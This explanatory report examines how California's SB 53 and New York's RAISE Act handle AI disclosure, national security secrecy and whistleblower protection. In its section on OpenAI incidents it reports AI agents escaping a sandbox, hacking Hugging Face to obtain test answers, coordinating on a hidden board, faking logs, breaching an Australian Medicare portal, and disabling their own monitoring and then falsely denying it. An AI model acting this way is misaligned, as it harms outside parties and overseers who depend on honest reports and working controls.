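# National AI Secrecy and Domestic Transparency and Whistleblower Protections

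## Why disclosure duties and national security secrecy conflict over AI

Private companies build the United States' frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Two states have passed laws to inform the public about the dangers of these models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required the companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. The federal government wants the country to stay ahead of rivals such as China, which gives it reasons to keep some of the same information secret. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether disclosure or secrecy should take priority when the two conflict.

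### Who builds the models, and who knows about them

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that has trained or started training one is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" frontier developer if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a thief who takes them gets most of what the developer paid for.

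Nearly all of this work happens in industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies made 87, universities made one, and collaborations and other bodies made the rest. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and "notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so these counts are only a rough guide to who builds frontier models.

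The companies already withhold much about their models. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased systems, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company before release, and outsiders could not see their capabilities during that time.

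A government that guards military secrets usually starts with its own files and staff. To guard AI secrets, it would have to start with those of AI companies. The weights, training methods and test results are on company computers, and many of the engineers who understand them have made no secrecy commitment to the US government.

### Trade secrets, confidential filings and classified information

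People in this dispute use the word "secret" for three things that work quite differently in law.

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh 2025) gives two basic conditions for a trade secret: the company must protect the information and the public must not already know it, and the secrecy must give it commercial value. Model weights easily qualify. Research ideas, knowledge of which approaches failed, and even the fact that a developer has achieved some capability can also qualify. No official has to approve the claim, and the company can end the secrecy at any time by publishing the information.

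Trade secrets can limit what the disclosure laws reveal. SB 53 lets developers redact, or remove, parts of a document before publication to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Hattingh, writing about the state bills in draft, worried that a developer might redact an entire new testing procedure and still comply if a competitor could reconstruct the procedure from its basic premise alone.

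A confidential filing is a document that a company gives a government on the condition that it stays hidden from the public. Under SB 53, for example, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. The act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The legislators wrote in the act that publishing such reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Some secrecy was therefore part of the disclosure law from the start. But the confidentiality rules bind only the government that receives the filing, so the company remains free to publish the same facts.

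Classified information is secret because a federal official has decided that it should be. The rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, the National Archives office that oversees the system still named that order as the source of the rules in August 2026. An official may classify information only if four conditions all hold:

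1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The United States government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of the categories in the order.
4. The official can identify or describe damage to national security that one could reasonably expect from its disclosure.

The official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how grave the damage would be. After that, only people with a security clearance may receive it, and only the government can declassify it. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or to spare anyone embarrassment.

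Much AI research would fit the categories of information that can be classified, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, cryptology, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. The second condition, that the government own or control the information, is harder to meet. If a company discovers something with its own money on its own machines, the government does not obviously own or control the discovery. Certain information about nuclear weapons is the main exception. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, this information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a student working from library books. Other information is open until an official classifies it.

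### Who receives a disclosure

Disclosure varies as much as secrecy does, depending on who hears.

Publication is meant to make information available to everyone. Some object to it for that reason, because an analyst in Beijing can read the safety plan on a developer's website as easily as a researcher in Berkeley can.

A report to a state agency reaches a few officials, who can investigate or prepare an emergency response. SB 53 does not require these officials to hold federal clearances.

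Disclosure to federal officials has been largely voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models by arrangement with their developers. An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design another voluntary framework, through which developers could give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order also set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computers. Information mostly flows to the government, not from the government to the public. The administration had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to produce key documents about the framework after a lawsuit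 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The remaining channel is an employee who tells an outsider, and the company does not control what that employee discloses. Whistleblower protection makes it illegal to punish a worker for reporting wrongdoing or danger to a recipient named in the law. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not name journalists as recipients.

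Unlike the other two kinds of secrecy, classification closes most of these channels at once. A developer can report a trade secret to California officials in confidence without losing trade secret protection. But it may not publish classified information or send it to state officials who lack clearances, and an employee who passes it to a reporter risks prosecution. The only outsiders they can still tell are federal officials with clearances.

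### One finding as a warning and a secret

The same test result can be both a public safety warning and a national security secret. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into an operating system used by hospitals, banks and government offices. The people who run those computers need to know so they can repair them before someone else's model finds the same flaws. Outside researchers also need to know, to judge whether the company can stop its customers from misusing the model. But a rival state would learn from a public announcement that the capability is achievable and which company has it. If the announcement names the flaws, the rival's hackers can use them immediately. American intelligence agencies may also want some of the flaws left unrepaired for a time so they can use them against foreign computers.

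Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), first published on April 7, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

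Anthropic told the public about the capability but gave technical details only for flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many of the others, it posted a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that will later prove what the company knew in April but reveals nothing in the meantime. It gave the model to a group of large technology firms and other partners, and to more than 40 further organizations that maintain critical software, and announced no plan for general release. It was also talking to US officials about the model's offensive and defensive uses. In the same document that warned of the capability, Anthropic presented it as one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

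The split works well when someone can fix the flaw, because the reason for withholding the details mostly disappears once users have installed the repair. Encryption is harder because replacing a method that half the internet relies on takes years, and the details stay dangerous all that time. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on December 2 that the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. The British agency had learned of it from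 its American partner through classified channels. The owner of an online shop now knows that some encryption is weaker than people thought, but officials have not said whether the shop's encryption is affected.

Under the four conditions for classification, the status of the hypothetical developer's result depends almost entirely on whose information it is, because the flaws fit the categories and the damage is easy to describe. While the result is only in the developer's files, the government has a weak claim to it, unless a contract or other agreement gives it a stronger one. If a federal agency then runs the same model through its classified tests and gets the same result, the agency has produced that information and an official may classify it. The company could then lawfully print "this model can break that operating system" on its website even while a federal office keeps the same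 sentence secret. To prevent that, officials would need the company's consent or some power other than ordinary classification.

### The question and three answers to it

Would keeping a national lead in AI secret require the government to override disclosure laws and employee protections? What would be lost if it did?

Whether an override is necessary depends partly on what developers have to publish. A safety plan that explains how a company decides when a model is too dangerous is quite different from instructions for building the model. It also depends on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. California's legislators allowed for this in SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Zhang and Henderson think that, in the nuclear field, the Atomic Energy Act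 may already leave states no room to regulate what AI models reveal.

The loss could be large, because the California law, SB 53, consists mostly of disclosure duties, and without them the state would have little left to enforce. An earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, would have set direct rules on how developers operate, but the governor vetoed it. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes SB 53 as a step back from that approach. The new law relies on transparency and reporting to reach similar goals.

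This conflict has produced three competing positions. People who put secrecy first think disclosure duties should yield wherever they could help a rival. Their premise resembles that of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* accused the leading American labs of all but handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. Defenders of the state laws want the duties and the employee protections to stay in force, because developers can already redact what would endanger national security and the public has few other ways to learn of a danger. Advocates of confidential oversight would send the sensitive details to officials or inspectors who can keep them secret. AI Frontiers made a similar proposal, in which developers would tell the government more about their unreleased models and the government would help protect those models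 from theft.

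## What California and New York require AI developers to disclose

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share most of their wording. Legislators rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026 through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeats SB 53's main definitions almost word for word. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states.

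Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". In both laws it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

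Developers publish some of the required documents on their own websites, but they send reports on accidents and on the risks of unreleased models to a state office in confidence. As a result, less becomes public than the word "transparency" in SB 53's official title suggests.

### What the public can read

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a safety plan (a "frontier AI framework"), publish it on its website and comply with it. The plan must cover ten subjects, including which capabilities could make a model catastrophic, how the company tests for them, what safeguards it then adds, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. The plan must also describe how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages risks from its own use of its models,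 including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The other subjects are more administrative, such as how the company follows industry standards and when it updates the plan.

The legislators chose the subjects each plan must cover and let the companies decide what to say about them. One developer's plan could treat a model as dangerous once it gives useful help to a trained biologist, another's only once it can guide a novice through every step, and both could comply. But a company that breaks its published plan violates state law. The company must review the plan at least once a year. The act does not forbid changes that weaken the plan, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

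The other main public document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include the model's release date, the languages it handles, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and the company's website and contact details. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety plan. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. Because the act requires only summaries, developers can keep the test questions and raw results private.

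Deployment means letting a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving a third party access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April was probably a deployment, since its partners received the model to secure their own software. A model that only the developer's staff use requires no transparency report, however capable it is.

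SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their safety plans. The ban can cover statements outside the documents the act requires, such as those in an interview or a blog post. Statements that a company made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

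### What only the state receives

Every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They can choose another reasonable schedule if they notify the office in writing. These summaries are the state's only regular source of information about models that customers have not yet used.

The second confidential filing is the report of a critical safety incident, which both large and smaller frontier developers must make. Any of four events qualifies:

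1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

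Only the deception clause covers near misses. The theft clause requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, perhaps the event national security officials fear most, only if it leads to injury or death.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The office's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

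Like the internal-use summaries, incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027 the office will also give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise national security or the other protected interests. There are few frontier developers, so officials may have to be vague to keep a company anonymous.

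An accident can therefore be serious enough that the developer must report it to the state, but neither the developer nor the state has to tell the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that California does require hacked companies to reveal data breaches.

### How New York's law differs

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did, so a company cannot wait for its own investigation to finish before it reports.

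| Duty | Who sees the result | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan (large developers) | The public | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" them |
| Transparency report | The public | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Summary of risk from internal use (large developers) | The state office, which may share it in New York | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to |
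| Critical safety incident report | The state office and agencies it shares the report with | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Ownership and contact statement (large developers) | The state office, which publishes a list of filers | None | Every two years, or sooner after a change |
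| Official summary of incidents | Legislators and the governor | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 |

New York's incident reports and internal-use summaries are also exempt from its public records law, and they stay exempt after the office shares them with another government body. The office "may consider" national security risks before sharing a report, a weaker instruction than California's. The New York State Senate bill also lets the office write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, for example for information that emerges after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53, so the legislature would have to amend the act to require developers to report more kinds of incident.

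California allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish the basic transparency report. New York can also fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its ownership statement, and it charges large developers for the cost of running the office.

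### How the laws make room for national security

New York copied SB 53's redaction clause. In both states, a developer may redact a passage only when necessary to protect a listed interest, such as public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer makes this decision without needing an official's approval. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the developer can shorten an explanation that would itself reveal the secret. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, which would let an investigator compare it with the published version.

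The previous section described a hypothetical model that can break into an operating system used by hospitals. Its developer could report that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, redact the description of the operating system's flaws, and give public safety as the reason. Redacting the whole finding would be harder to justify, because the developer can redact only what is necessary.

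The redaction clause covers documents that developers publish. It does not mention the confidential filings, so it gives developers no right to remove sensitive passages from the incident reports they send to state officials. If a passage is classified, whether those officials can lawfully receive it is a separate question.

The laws' definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the military lawfully uses a frontier model in an operation that could kill more than 50 people, the developer does not have to assess that danger in its safety plan or summarize it for the state. The exclusion does not apply to the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control, which depend on death or bodily injury and do not use the term "catastrophic risk". If a model escaped control during a lawful federal operation and injured one person, the developer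 would still have to report the incident, unless another exception applied.

Federal incident reporting can replace state incident reporting. Each state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and the state will treat it as compliant for as long as it does. If the developer then breaks the federal standard, it violates state law. The developer must still meet the state's requirements for safety plans and transparency reports.

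California and New York differ on whether they would still receive incident reports from developers that use a federal reporting option. California can designate a federal standard under which it receives no reports, so its emergency officials might hear of an incident only if a federal agency told them. New York requires a developer that uses the federal option to send the state office a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. If a federal agency classified those reports, New York's requirement would conflict with the rule that only people with clearances may receive them. California's version would avoid that conflict but leave the state uninformed.

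Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 makes an exception where its requirements strictly conflict with a developer's federal contract. Suppose an intelligence agency buys a customized model under a contract that forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the agency about the model's failures. If the model causes a critical safety incident, the developer cannot report it to California without breaching the contract, so SB 53 does not require the report. If the contract only required the developer to notify the agency first, the developer would usually have time to do that and still report to California.

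SB 53's exception for federal contracts does not require the contract to protect a real secret, and it is not limited to contracts that predate the act. On its face, a federal agency could therefore exempt a company from part of SB 53 by writing a conflicting term into a contract, without a new law from Congress and without classifying anything. The company would have to agree, and it would keep any duties that do not conflict with the contract. New York's law has no such exception, so a developer with the same contract would have to argue that federal law preempts the state duty.

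### Which OpenAI incidents were reportable

Several accidents in 2026 tested the definition of a critical safety incident. The best documented began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined the models to a sandbox, an environment isolated from the open internet. KQED, citing OpenAI's account, reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that could fetch software from outside, and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might store the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

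Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before OpenAI did. The San Francisco news site Mission Local later described findings by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had found a hidden message board that agents used to communicate. Some 700 agents joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

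At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He is clearly right about three of the four clauses. The clause on stolen weights doesn't apply because the models took credentials, and the clause on loss of control doesn't apply because nobody has reported an injury. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but the harm would have had to reach more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

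It is harder to say whether the deception clause covers the OpenAI incident. The clause applies even when no one is harmed, and its exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, and agents that fake their own logs in such a test may well be using deceptive techniques to subvert their developer's monitoring. KQED describes the law more narrowly, as covering only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

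The remaining question is whether they did so in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act sets no measure for this. One could argue that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company while falsifying records is good evidence of a greater risk, or that the models were only trying to get a higher test score and came nowhere near causing a catastrophe. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their report in late August, after Snow had testified. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle how the deception clause applies to faked logs.

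The breach of an Australian health data portal is easier to classify. It was not reportable under SB 53 unless the agent also hid its actions from OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 does not require an incident to happen in California, so the location would not have excused OpenAI from reporting. But the agent took no model weights, the effects fell far short of the required harm, and breaking into someone else's system does not count as deceiving the developer.

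Australia might not have learned of even a reportable breach. California would have received the report in confidence, and SB 53 does not authorize state officials to forward such reports to foreign governments.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

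These cases come closest to the deception clause. An agent that openly turns off a monitor because it misread an instruction has weakened the developer's monitoring without deceiving anyone, so that act alone is not reportable. A false denial is deceptive, and it would be reportable if it served to keep the monitoring weak or to hide the change, and if the episode also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. That last condition is hard to judge because OpenAI is uncertain about the cause, and the company makes the first judgment itself. Any report it filed with California would be confidential.

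New York's shorter deadline would have made little difference in any of these incidents, because the RAISE Act uses the same definition. The New York office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more disclosure.

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack mainly because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it and OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. OpenAI also set the investigation's limits. According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and SB 53 did not require reports of those incidents either.

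### Compliance and enforcement so far

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

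The most specific public accusation came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that compared OpenAI's promises with its publications. It alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May, OpenAI had published a safety plan, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each requiring particular safeguards.

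OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. It had assessed them under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyberattacks. But that framework does not assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project, and the summer's accidents had just illustrated that danger.

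OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complies. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. The accusation looks strong under the text of SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published plan and summarize the assessments it made under that plan. If OpenAI carried out the tier assessments, it should have summarized them and their results in its transparency reports, and if it did not, it seems to have departed from its plan. OpenAI's best answer would be that the two documents form a single system and that its published evaluations covered the substance. That would not explain the missing assessment for loss of control. OpenAI also could not treat the gap as a security redaction, because a developer must describe a redaction and, as far as security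 permits, publish the reason for it.

If a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, or 0.6 percent of the $500 million in revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large.

The Midas Project could make its case because both the plan and the reports on the models are public. Outsiders can't check the confidential filings in the same way. If a developer sent the state a thin summary of its internal risks, or decided that a serious accident fell below the threshold, only state officials or an employee could object, and the officials might not know there was anything to ask about.

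California's attorney general can find out more by investigating. Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information, so the state can pursue an accident that SB 53 did not require the company to report. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported the same week that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

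In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) gives the central allegation, that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than anything in SB 53 and covers conduct that harms or endangers the community at large, whether or not an accident met the definition of a critical safety incident. The suit is therefore a poor measure of how well SB 53's reporting duties work, although a trial could reveal facts that those duties left confidential.

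State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier, vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits of companies' safety practices. Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the law as a first step toward better evidence about AI risks and recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

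OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, also urged California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposals included a duty to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to a Ukrainian-language report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). More monitoring would help a developer notice an escape like the one in the summer. The state would hear of more such escapes only if legislators also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, and the public would still depend on the company or the state to disclose them.

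## What protects AI company employees who raise safety concerns

State officials have little way of knowing that a developer's confidential report is missing or incomplete unless an employee tells them. An employee who does so may lose their job, or company shares that are worth more to them than the job. California now limits what a company can do to such an employee, but the campaign for a right to warn began over the companies' own contracts.

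### The agreements behind "A Right to Warn"

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a US Senate hearing that departing staff also had to keep the agreement secret, according to the San Francisco Public Press. His former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong agreement and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

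*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 4, 2024, asked AI companies to change these practices. Its thirteen signatories, including Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, were current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

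They asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. It will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity and other benefits that people have already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It will let them raise concerns with those same recipients and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
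4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that people with confidential evidence should avoid releasing it unnecessarily, and should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public. The letter does not mention classified information, probably because it was addressed to companies. Even a company willing to forgive a leak of its own trade secrets cannot give anyone permission to release a government secret.

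OpenAI said it had reversed its non-disparagement policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements also required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that OpenAI claims to have fixed those agreements too. These changes removed a serious threat, but a company can rewrite its policy again, and a policy does not normally give a dismissed employee the right to sue.

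Later campaigns have been larger. Senator Grassley's office published a letter from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, supporting a federal whistleblower bill. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". That is many more than the four OpenAI employees who signed in 2024, though the petition was not about whistleblowing. It also counts only employees who were willing to sign, and this debate is most concerned with those who stay quiet.

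### Which employees and which dangers SB 53 covers

California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. Before SB 53, it was of limited use to someone worried about AI safety, because a developer could take large risks without breaking any law.

SB 53 made more conduct illegal, which extended the older whistleblower law's protection to more reports. Any employee is now protected when telling a government agency that a developer has broken its published safety plan, misled the public about catastrophic risk or failed to report a critical safety incident. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counts this broader protection as the act's main success for whistleblowers.

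The act also added protection for reporting a danger when nobody has broken a law. The report has to meet three conditions:

1. The person is a "covered employee", one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. The report concerns a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk.
3. The employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

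A safety researcher might find that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. If her managers follow the company's published plan, judge the risk acceptable and release the model, they may have broken no law. SB 53 would still protect her if she reported the danger.

An employee who is worried about a danger too small to count as a catastrophic risk might have no protection. LawAI points out that 49 expected deaths would fall short of the threshold, which is more than 50, and that hundreds of deaths at different times and places might also fall short, because the harm must come from a single incident. A cyberattack that a criminal directs with the model's help generally does not count either, however large it is.

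SB 53 can protect employees before any harm occurs, because a catastrophic risk is by definition something that may happen in the future. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause, and the newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. Both make the rule sound even narrower than it is. Rosenberg is right about the practical effect, though, because someone deciding whether to risk a career has to guess how a court would apply a 50-person threshold to a technology that has never caused such an accident.

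It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee, and a court may have to decide. The definition might include only the safety team, but LawAI thinks it could also include anyone who works on information security, because the act defines a critical safety incident more broadly in its employment rules than in its reporting rules. The employment definition, as quoted in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025), includes a theft of model weights that results only in damage to, or loss of, property. A security engineer who guards the weights is plausibly responsible for that risk.

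Neither SB 53 nor California's older law protects contractors. This is a large gap because developers often hire contractors to test a model for dangerous behavior before its release. A full-time contractor on a long assignment might persuade a court that they are an employee, but relying on that would be a big risk for someone deciding whether to report. SB 53 also doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluation companies.

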